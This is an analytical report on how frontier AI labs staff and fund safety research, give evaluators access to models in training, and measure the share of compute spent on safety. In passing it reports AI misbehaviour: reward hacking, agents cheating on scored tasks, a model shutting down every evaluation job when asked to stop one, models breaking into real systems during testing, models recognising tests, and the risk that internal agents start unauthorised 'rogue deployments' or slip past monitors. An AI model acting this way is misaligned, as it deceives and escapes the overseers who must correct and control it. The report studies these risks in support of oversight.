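After leadership approves a new post on a team, filling it can take months, whether the manager hires from outside or transfers someone from another team. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, point out that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A safety team with 20 approved new posts may therefore have the same people a year later.

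A transfer brings in someone who already knows the lab's models and code, but takes that person away from another team. OpenAI moved people out of its Superalignment team in 2024 and into alignment work during its slowdown in 2026.

Many of the engineers a safety team depends on belong to other teams. They maintain the training software, repair failed jobs and adapt tools to each new model. Suppose 20 of them support every research team at a lab, and a frontier training run takes 15 of them for a month. The remaining five can handle about a quarter of the usual requests. A safety team might then keep its headcount and its full share of chips but be unable to study the new model, because nobody has time to adapt the team's tools.

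Launches also take researchers' time. If ten people on a team of 50 each spend six weeks of a 13-week quarter on a launch, the team loses 60 of its 650 person-weeks, or 9 percent. Some of that work may be safety work, such as testing the model for dangerous capabilities, but it still takes time away from research on later models. A lab can't measure this loss from headcount alone, but it could if it recorded person-weeks by project.

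### A separate safety team or safety staff in model teams

A lab can put its safety researchers in a separate team with its own leader and budget, or place them inside the teams that train models. OpenAI moved towards the second arrangement when it disbanded its Superalignment team, and people in the field disagreed about whether this was a loss.

Several AI safety experts told Holmes, who writes for The Information, that isolating the Superalignment team might have been a problem all along, partly because it could set the two sides against each other. A researcher working beside the people training a model also hears about changes while there is still time to test them. If a new reward is teaching the model to cheat, an embedded researcher might notice on the second day, while a separate team might not see the model until weeks later, when fixing the problem means repeating the training.

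Holmes thought the critics still had good reason to be sceptical. The new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman, and the safety committee that OpenAI had just set up consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the board. Embedded researchers face a similar problem lower in the organisation. The manager responsible for the release date also decides what they work on, and they are the easiest people to reassign when the launch needs another engineer.

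The leader of a separate safety team can refuse to lend out its staff, defend unwelcome results and request chips for the team. But OpenAI's Superalignment team had two senior leaders and apparently still couldn't get the chips it wanted. Without a protected budget, a separate team is isolated from the rest of the lab but has little independence.

OpenAI's combined division for alignment and post-training is better suited to work on the next release than to long-term safety research. A lab probably needs both embedded safety researchers and a separate safety team. The embedded researchers could report to the head of the separate team, who would decide when to lend them to a launch.

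### What the headcounts include

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. In 2023, The Information reported 300 employees at Anthropic and 770 at OpenAI. These figures cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. The counts of OpenAI's researchers come from one current executive and one former employee.

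| Lab | Date | Staff | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | 300 | All employees |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 | All employees |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 770 | All employees |
| OpenAI | Before the 2024 departures | about 30 | Staff working on the safety of future, much more capable AI |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | about 16 | The same group |
| OpenAI | Late 2025 | about 500 | Research staff of all kinds |

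The counts of 16 safety staff and 500 researchers don't give a reliable estimate of the share of OpenAI's researchers who work on safety. Dividing them gives 3 percent, but they are more than a year apart, and the 16 excludes everyone who worked on the safety of current models. In 2023 Leike put that group at probably more than a hundred people, so the share can vary severalfold depending on who counts as safety staff.

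A company-wide count would be even less useful for Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, because their parent companies employ many people in other businesses. Labs also differ in which work they do in-house. In March 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, had 27 openings for human-data work, such as labelling training examples, which other labs tend to outsource or advertise less openly. Including those jobs would make its research staff look larger relative to other labs'.

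Hiring pages show where the labs want to grow. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, compared with 31 and 28 percent for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 openings in all and roughly 50 in research. They didn't separate safety from other research, but Epoch AI now archives both labs' postings every day, so someone could count the safety posts month by month from the job descriptions.

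Anyone counting a lab's safety staff would have to decide how to classify jobs like the ones in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Anthropic was looking for specialists in particular catastrophic harms, at salaries in the mid- to upper-$200,000s, to test its models and strengthen its defences before release. Much of this is safeguards work. A lab could hire a hundred such people as its customer base grows without adding anyone to study how to align its next model.

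### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the company's AGI safety group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that August. The group worked on ways to keep AGI, meaning AI that can do most valuable human work, from causing a catastrophe. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but could not speak for everyone's reasons. In the statement Goldman quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson did not dispute the numbers and said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

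Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so not all of Superalignment's research ended with the team. Others continued safety research at a competitor, so their departures reduced OpenAI's safety staff but not the industry's. Goldman's list of departures includes Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who has since co-written two studies of automated safety research on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, one of them with Leike.

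OpenAI has since reorganised its research divisions and moved researchers to alignment work, so the figure of 16 is a poor guide to its current staffing.

### Why people and chips need one budget

Anthropic's staff grew about eighteenfold between 2023 and September 2026, while its annualized compute spending grew about ninetyfold. Compute spending per employee therefore rose from roughly $1.4 million a year to $7.5 million. Much of that compute serves customers, but the change is large enough that a staffing plan made separately from the plan for chips would soon be wrong.

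If half of OpenAI's chip fleet at the end of 2025 went to R&D, its 500 researchers had an average of about 1,740 H100-equivalents each. At $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would cost $2.4 million a month for each researcher. The average includes frontier training runs, so someone running small experiments would have had far fewer.

A common way to relate the two inputs is this formula:

progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

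The formula comes from Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the post to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt built the formula for AI research in general, particularly the search for better algorithms, and its exponents may not apply to safety research. Greenblatt was unsure of the exponents even for the original use, and considered 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order.

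With these exponents, 1 percent more labor raises the rate of progress by about 0.55 percent, and 1 percent more compute raises it by about 0.45 percent. Doubling both doubles the rate. "Labor" means how fast the existing staff work, so doubling it means everyone does two hours of work in one. Hiring twice as many people helps less, because they have to coordinate and some will try the same things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same distinction and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has.

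Suppose the example lab's safety team has 50 researchers for its 5,000 chips. The table shows what happens if leadership doubles the staff, the chips or both. In each case, one researcher uses an equal share of the team's chips to run the fine-tuning study described earlier, which needs 12,600 GPU-hours.

| Change | Researchers | Chips | Chips per researcher | Time for the study | Rate of progress |
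|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 5.3 days | 1.00 |
| Double the staff | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 10.5 days | At most 1.46 |
| Double the chips | 50 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.6 days | 1.37 |
| Double both | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 5.3 days | At most 2.00 |

If a lab doubles its staff but not its compute, it makes at most 46 percent more progress, and each researcher waits twice as long for results. An executive could therefore truthfully announce that the safety team had doubled even though each member's work had slowed.

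Whether researchers or chips are the better buy depends on the price. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the monthly cost of an average Anthropic employee above $100,000. Dividing the third quarter's personnel spending by the September headcount gives about $107,600 a month, most of it stock. At that price, 50 more researchers cost $5.4 million a month, and 5,000 more chips at $1.95 an hour cost $7.0 million. Hiring looks like the better buy if labor's exponent is 0.55. If it is 0.3, chips are much the better buy, because doubling them adds 62 percent, while doubling the staff adds at most 23 percent.

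The right exponents for staff and compute surely vary within safety research. A group working on mathematical arguments gains almost nothing from more chips, while a group that retrains large models may have more ideas than it has the compute to test. To spend its next $5 million well, a lab should ask each group whether staff or compute is limiting its work, and the answer may change within a year.

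### What happens when agents supply the labor

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are now the bottleneck for alignment research at Anthropic, and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Leike, a co-author, had earlier complained of a shortage of compute at OpenAI. Anthropic's shortage would call for shifting the budget toward staff, whereas OpenAI's would have called for shifting it toward compute.

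AI agents offer a way around the hiring problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, the successor to the H100. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on.

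For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs may also have made the model worse at following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered its score on this, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but the samples were too small to tell a real loss from chance. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents reran the same method to try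 to get a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

Even so, agents cost far less than people. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour and estimated an agent's inference at about $4 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one person's pay for an eight-hour day. The monthly cost of an average Anthropic employee would pay for 37 agents running around the clock for a month.

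Agents can replace human hours only on suitable work, and these tasks suited agents very well because each had benchmarks that showed within minutes whether one method was better than another. Someone first had to choose or build those benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep doing that and to refine the methods the agents find. They also warn that new or rare faults may have no benchmark. A team that replaced its people with agents might therefore get very good only at fixing faults it already knew about.

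The experiments also used little compute. At half a GPU-hour each, 150 attempts take 75 GPU-hours. If each attempt were a 210-GPU-hour fine-tuning run on a model with 100 billion parameters, they would take 31,500 GPU-hours, or about two and a half days on 500 chips. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, so each test could need many long runs. Agents would supply plenty of ideas for fixing such faults, but the team would have to wait for chips to test them.

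How much it would wait depends on how well labor can stand in for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures this:

progress = (0.45 × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.55 × labor^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights here are Greenblatt's, to make the comparison easy. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. Above 1, the two inputs replace each other fairly well, and below 1 a shortage of either holds back the other. With compute fixed, faster labor has these effects:

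| Increase in labor speed | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The value of σ hardly matters for a twofold speed-up, but it matters a great deal for a tenfold one. If σ is 0.5, adding agents without adding chips cannot raise the rate of progress above 2.2 times its old level.

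METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times faster to double the pace of improvement, but calls that figure very uncertain.

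Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. When agents make researchers faster, a lab has a strong incentive to increase their R&D compute in proportion. With Greenblatt's exponents, the extra chips would account for 45 percent of the gain, and AI's share would be 44 percent instead of 80. This assumes a lab can get more chips at a steady price, which is doubtful for a company that has been paying a premium for half its compute.

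If Tadepalli is right about the incentive, agents will make the competition for chips worse. The example lab has 5,000 chips for safety research and 21,000 for capability research outside the frontier training run. If agents made everyone four times faster, they would solve the hiring problem for the safety team, but also for every team it competes with for chips. If each group then asked for four times as many chips, the two groups would request 104,000 in total, more than the lab's entire fleet.

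## When safety teams get access to models still in training

Even with plenty of chips and staff, a safety team can't do much about a model it can't access. Copying a checkpoint is easy, but the team also needs permission to use it, available chips to run it on, and an engineer to make the team's tools work with it. Having all of these earlier lets the team change more about the model.

### From the first checkpoint to release

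Suppose the example lab's frontier run takes 90 days on 30,000 GPUs. The first checkpoints can continue text but are bad at following instructions, so evaluators usually fine-tune a copy before giving it tasks. They can then measure what the model knows about dangerous topics such as making pathogens, and whether its skills are growing faster than expected. If they find a problem on day 30, the training team can change the data for the remaining 60 days. If they find it on day 80 and the only remedy is to return to the day-30 checkpoint, the lab must repeat 50 days of training, or 36 million GPU-hours.

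While a model is still in training, the training team controls the checkpoints and knows which are usable, so the safety team depends on its cooperation. The safety team also needs enough chips to load the model, and an engineer may have to adapt the evaluation software whenever the training code changes.

In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. Safety teams can look for unwanted behavior at this stage and for the rewards that reinforce it. Anthropic lost only three days of training on Mythos Preview in February 2026 because it noticed the reward hacking early. To catch a problem that quickly, researchers need the practice tasks, the model's attempts at them and its raw reasoning, the unedited text it writes while working out an answer.

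Once employees start using the model, it may work as an agent with access to the lab's own code and clusters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could then start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any customer sees it. The safety team can learn a lot from watching the model do real work, which it is less likely to mistake for a test. The team can still restrict the model's tools, add monitoring or ask for more post-training. It needs permission to read colleagues' sessions, as well as chips and engineers to keep the monitors running.

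Once the final model is ready, the lab can add safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay the release. It can also train the model further, but the new version has to be tested again, which also delays the release. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same underlying model, which shows how much a lab can change at this stage without retraining.

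Testing only the final model also leaves important questions open. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, lists four claims a lab must be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during internal use.
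- The lab would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Tests of a finished model provide evidence mainly about the second claim. Checking the first and third requires records that only someone inside the lab can see.

### Why early results may not hold

Post-training and better software around a model can both give it skills that its earlier checkpoints lacked. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said a better harness (the software that lets a model act as an agent) could help a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The final model might therefore be able to break into a simulated network even if an early checkpoint can't.

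A dangerous skill that evaluators find early is likely to persist, although later training may teach the model to refuse to use it. Behavior is less predictable. A checkpoint that cheats on its tasks may stop after engineers fix the rewards, or it may learn to cheat only when it detects no checks. A later checkpoint that behaves better may just have become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests.

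Long gaps between tests make this worse. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a lab tested a single training run at sixfold intervals, the test before the final one would come when it had used only a sixth of the run's compute. A lab would do better to run quick tests on frequent checkpoints and repeat the most important ones on the version it plans to use or sell.

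### How long testers have had

The published record mixes tests that came before release with reviews that came months after it.

| Assessment | Version studied | Who studied it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Reportedly earlier versions in many tests | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, reportedly |
| Claude Opus 4 pilot risk report, 2025 | Released model | Anthropic, with a review by METR | Finished about five months after release |
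| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | First version meant for internal agent tools | Anthropic's alignment, interpretability and security staff | 24 hours before staff could use it in those tools |
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models | METR | February 16 to March 16, not tied to a release |

The figures for o3 come from an April 2025 Financial Times report. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while some testers of the newer models had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be "more cautious, not less". *OpenAI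 Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary of the same report, adds that the tests often used earlier versions of the models.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it launched. Both claims are plausible. An automated test that once took weeks can finish overnight if chips are available, but people still need time to try unexpected attacks, fine-tune a copy of the model to draw out hidden skills, and interpret odd results. All these accounts come from one newspaper's sources, so they are better evidence that testers felt rushed than of how long each test took.

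Anthropic's day of testing for Mythos Preview was short too, but it came much earlier in the model's development. It was Anthropic's first alignment assessment before internal deployment, according to the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a model and its tests. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tested whether the model would try to copy its own weights out of the company and whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous skills. They also replayed a week of real requests from employees. The model passed, and staff could use it from February 24, more than a month before Anthropic announced it publicly.

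In testing and early internal use, Anthropic saw the model take reckless measures on rare occasions. When asked to stop one evaluation, it shut down every evaluation job on the system. A day of testing is too short to catch most behavior that rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 long tasks, and a team can run 500 two-hour tasks at a time. In 24 hours the team can run 6,000 tasks, which gives it a 45 percent chance of seeing the behavior. In a week it can run 42,000, and the chance rises to more than 98 percent. Seven times as many chips would give the same chance in one day, but the staff would have only that day to read the results.

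A lab can also shorten or skip such a period unless a rule prevents it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and cited the delay of Mythos among the costly choices Anthropic had made for safety. The delay supports his point about release, but Anthropic's staff were already using the model by then.

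Risk reports have tended to arrive even later. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 on August 20, 2025, and needed another 67 days for drafting and reviews. Anthropic planned from the start to publish its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after launch. METR published its outside review on March 12, 2026, a month after the version it reviewed. The model is already on sale when reviews come this late, but they can still improve the next model's training.

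In a pilot with four labs, METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, whether or not a launch was coming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down. The report is the best public evidence of outside access to Google's unreleased models, though it covers the industry as a whole and avoids inviting comparisons between companies.

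METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found some in the system as it stood on and before July 21, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A tester who saw only the finished model could not have found them. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

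### Reasons for keeping people out

Security is a serious reason to limit copies of an unreleased model. *Update on Security at METR* reports that attackers stole METR's key to public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A lab has good reason to hesitate before sending model weights to an organization under that kind of attack, but it can avoid most of the danger by having evaluators work on the lab's machines. The lab's own safety researchers already do, so the security argument for limiting their access is even weaker.

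Labs also want to keep their methods from competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's assessment of its research speed harder to check. But he defended them by arguing that rivals could use the withheld details to speed up their own research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). This is a reason to limit what evaluators publish, but not what they see. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it let its technical employees read its Opus 4.6 report without the redactions.

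Testing an unfinished model can cause harm, especially when evaluators remove the controls that stop it from hacking. After its models got into real systems during security tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Those incidents were a sensible reason to pause hacking tests until the test environments were safe, but they would not have justified keeping evaluators away from training records or from tests that need no internet connection.

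Sharing models during training can also distract the training team. If the example lab released a checkpoint to evaluators every week, and an engineer needed two days to prepare each one, a 90-day run would take about 26 days of engineering time. For a training team of 100, that is roughly 0.4 percent of its working days. But the work might fall on the few people who know the system best while they are trying to rescue a failing run. The lab could automate the conversion before training starts and give the safety team its own engineer. Without that preparation, the training team can fairly complain, but the problem is poor planning rather than early access.

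### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and called on other labs to do the same. The evaluators would assess training processes as well as finished models. On October 15 the company said it had started with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their own conclusions.

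Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment team, according to Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026), an article in Japanese. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. The team works under an enforceable contract, separately from the rest of METR. It can't see customer data or legally privileged material. It needs explicit approval to see information about model architecture, because the evaluators also work with other labs and Anthropic considers such details rarely relevant to risk. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may state publicly how much access it had.

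This is a big change from earlier reviews, in which evaluators mostly worked from documents. When METR reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received five passages left out of the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions while reviewing the report's section on chemical and biological risks, Akinai reports.

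METR's published work so far provides little information about the new terms. Its October 20 review of Anthropic's August risk report took place under an older agreement, which let Anthropic block publication. The assessment of research speed ran from August 12 to October 29, so it overlapped with the new arrangement by only two weeks. Brinsa reports that METR received internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received a chance to use those models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

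Even the older reviews showed what inside access can add. In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low on July 15, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing private examples of past incidents, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared in the public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from July 15 had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that judgment 16 weeks later. An evaluator present in July could have raised it while Anthropic was still deciding how to use the models.

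*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too thinly staffed to be a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. METR took no payment for the research-speed assessment, but one member of that team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

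Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR needs Anthropic's goodwill, and after the spring pilot it admitted sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. But the October review shows that evaluators without authority can tell the public things a company's own report doesn't. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets a more useful test, warning that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

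Under the new terms, METR is Anthropic's only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have narrower arrangements, and talks with Hugging Face are at an early stage. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. If a government gave evaluators a legal right to stay, a lab could no longer end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Evaluators would still need a right to see each new checkpoint before employees start using it, and enough time to test it.

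## Measuring and auditing the share of compute that goes to safety

Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, but it has published its own estimate. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much AI R&D the company's models do themselves and how well the company can oversee its AI agents.

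Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). GPU-hours are easier to count than effort, but someone still has to decide which GPU-hours were for safety, and that decision can change the measured share severalfold.

### What Anthropic's 6 percent covers

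Anthropic's 6 percent figure is a share of its R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve Claude's customers. Anthropic counted projects with both a safety and a capability purpose as capability research, and it left out safeguards classifiers. Both choices lower the figure, so 6 percent is probably a low estimate of the compute that makes Anthropic's models safer. However, Anthropic produced the estimate itself, using its own definitions.

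The figure is lower as a share of all Anthropic's compute. If R&D took two-thirds of the total, roughly in line with the company's spending in the first half of 2026, safety research used about 4 percent. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would be about $400 million a quarter.

Four percent of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 47,600 H100-equivalents, more than twice the rough size of OpenAI's alignment pledge (20,600). The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because OpenAI's pledge was for the alignment of superintelligence, while Anthropic's figure covers safety research in general.

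Accounts conflict on what the disclosure's other compute figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D made up 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute, which is unrelated to safety's share. The other account is that safety work took 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, twice its 6 percent share of all R&D compute. If so, safety researchers relied on AI-driven work more heavily than their colleagues did, and AI-driven work used at most half of all R&D compute, because 12 percent of half is already safety's entire 6 percent.

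Anthropic cautioned that its figures cover only one week. A safety team's compute use can vary widely from week to week. The team described earlier, which needs 1,000 chips in most weeks and 10,000 in one week of each quarter, would use 1.7 percent of a 60,000-chip R&D fleet in an ordinary week and 16.7 percent in the busy one. Neither figure would match its quarterly average of 2.8 percent.

The week Anthropic chose also came before it reported its models' break-ins on July 30, so the estimate can't show whether the training pause that followed changed the split. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if labs agree to slow down together.

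The company also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of effort. If people are the bottleneck for its alignment research, as Wen and colleagues wrote, safety's share may be low partly because there are too few researchers to use more chips. It could also be low because executives refused researchers' requests for compute, which would call for a different remedy. Outsiders could tell the two apart if Anthropic published how much compute its safety teams requested as well as how much they used.

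OpenAI's closest disclosures don't measure the share of its compute that goes to safety. The 20 percent monitoring overhead Constantin reported is a percentage of the inference being monitored, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI does three times as much safety research as Anthropic. The measures OpenAI published in September track the pace of its research, not how much of it is for safety.

### What publication counts can measure

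When a lab doesn't disclose its compute split, outsiders can at least count its publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59posts from OpenAI's blog (from 2016 on), 86 from Anthropic's (from 2021 on) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (from 2023 on). Finke gave the titles to a language model, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share changed over time.

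The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, but also suggested that the share may have fallen because Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so their ranking is uncertain.

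One commenter on Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Another objected that labs publish little of their research on frontier language models. Finke replied that successful results should appear after about six months. The commenter answered that labs rarely share research that makes frontier models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work.

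Safety's share of a lab's publications can be much higher than its share of the lab's research. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capability projects. Safety makes up 10 percent of its projects but 47 percent of its publications. If the lab does the same research the next year and again publishes 8 safety projects, but only 3 capability projects, safety's share of publications rises to 73 percent.

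The method's other main weakness, which Finke named, is that it weights every publication equally, so a short blog post counts as much as a study that retrained a large model. Publication counts are useful for seeing how much safety research a lab shares, but they are a poor guide to how it uses its compute.

### How one lab can report 5 percent or 50

Even a lab that discloses how it uses its compute can arrive at very different safety shares, depending on what it counts as safety. The example lab has 5,000 chips for safety research, 4,000 for monitoring its frontier run and 21,000 for capability research outside that run. Suppose 6,000 of the 21,000 are used for projects that help both safety and capability. The table shows the safety shares the lab could report.

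| Total | Mixed work counted as capability | Mixed work split equally | Mixed work counted as safety | Mixed work and monitoring counted as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute (100,000 chips) | 5% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| R&D compute (60,000 chips) | 8% | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| R&D compute without the frontier run (30,000 chips) | 17% | 27% | 37% | 50% |

Anthropic's method is closest to the one that gives 8 percent. The lab could defend the other figures too, as long as it explained them. The danger is that a chief executive quotes the 50 percent in an interview without the explanation. Greg Brockman's remark that "so much of the compute" for Astra goes into safety and alignment could be true under the definition in the last column but false under the one in the first.

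The lab could also appear to devote more compute to safety without reallocating any. If it counted mixed work as capability research one year and as safety research the next, the reported safety share of its R&D compute would rise from 8 to 18 percent. A lab that changes its definitions should therefore recalculate the earlier year's figure under the new ones.

Safety's share can also change because the total changes. If the frontier run ended and its chips and monitors sat idle for a week, the lab would have 26,000 R&D chips in use, and safety's share of them would rise from 8 to 19 percent even though the safety team had no more compute than before.

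### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

Any published share of compute devoted to safety needs a rule for work that improves both safety and capabilities, because the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and training more capable models. It also includes running models inside the lab to help with any of these.

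Suppose a safety team discovers that a model cheats on its programming practice tasks. The team uses 2,000 GPU-hours to measure how often this happens and another 12,600 on a fine-tuning study to find corrected tasks that stop the cheating. The team does this work for safety, but correcting the tasks also improves the training data, and a model that solves programming problems properly is a better programmer.

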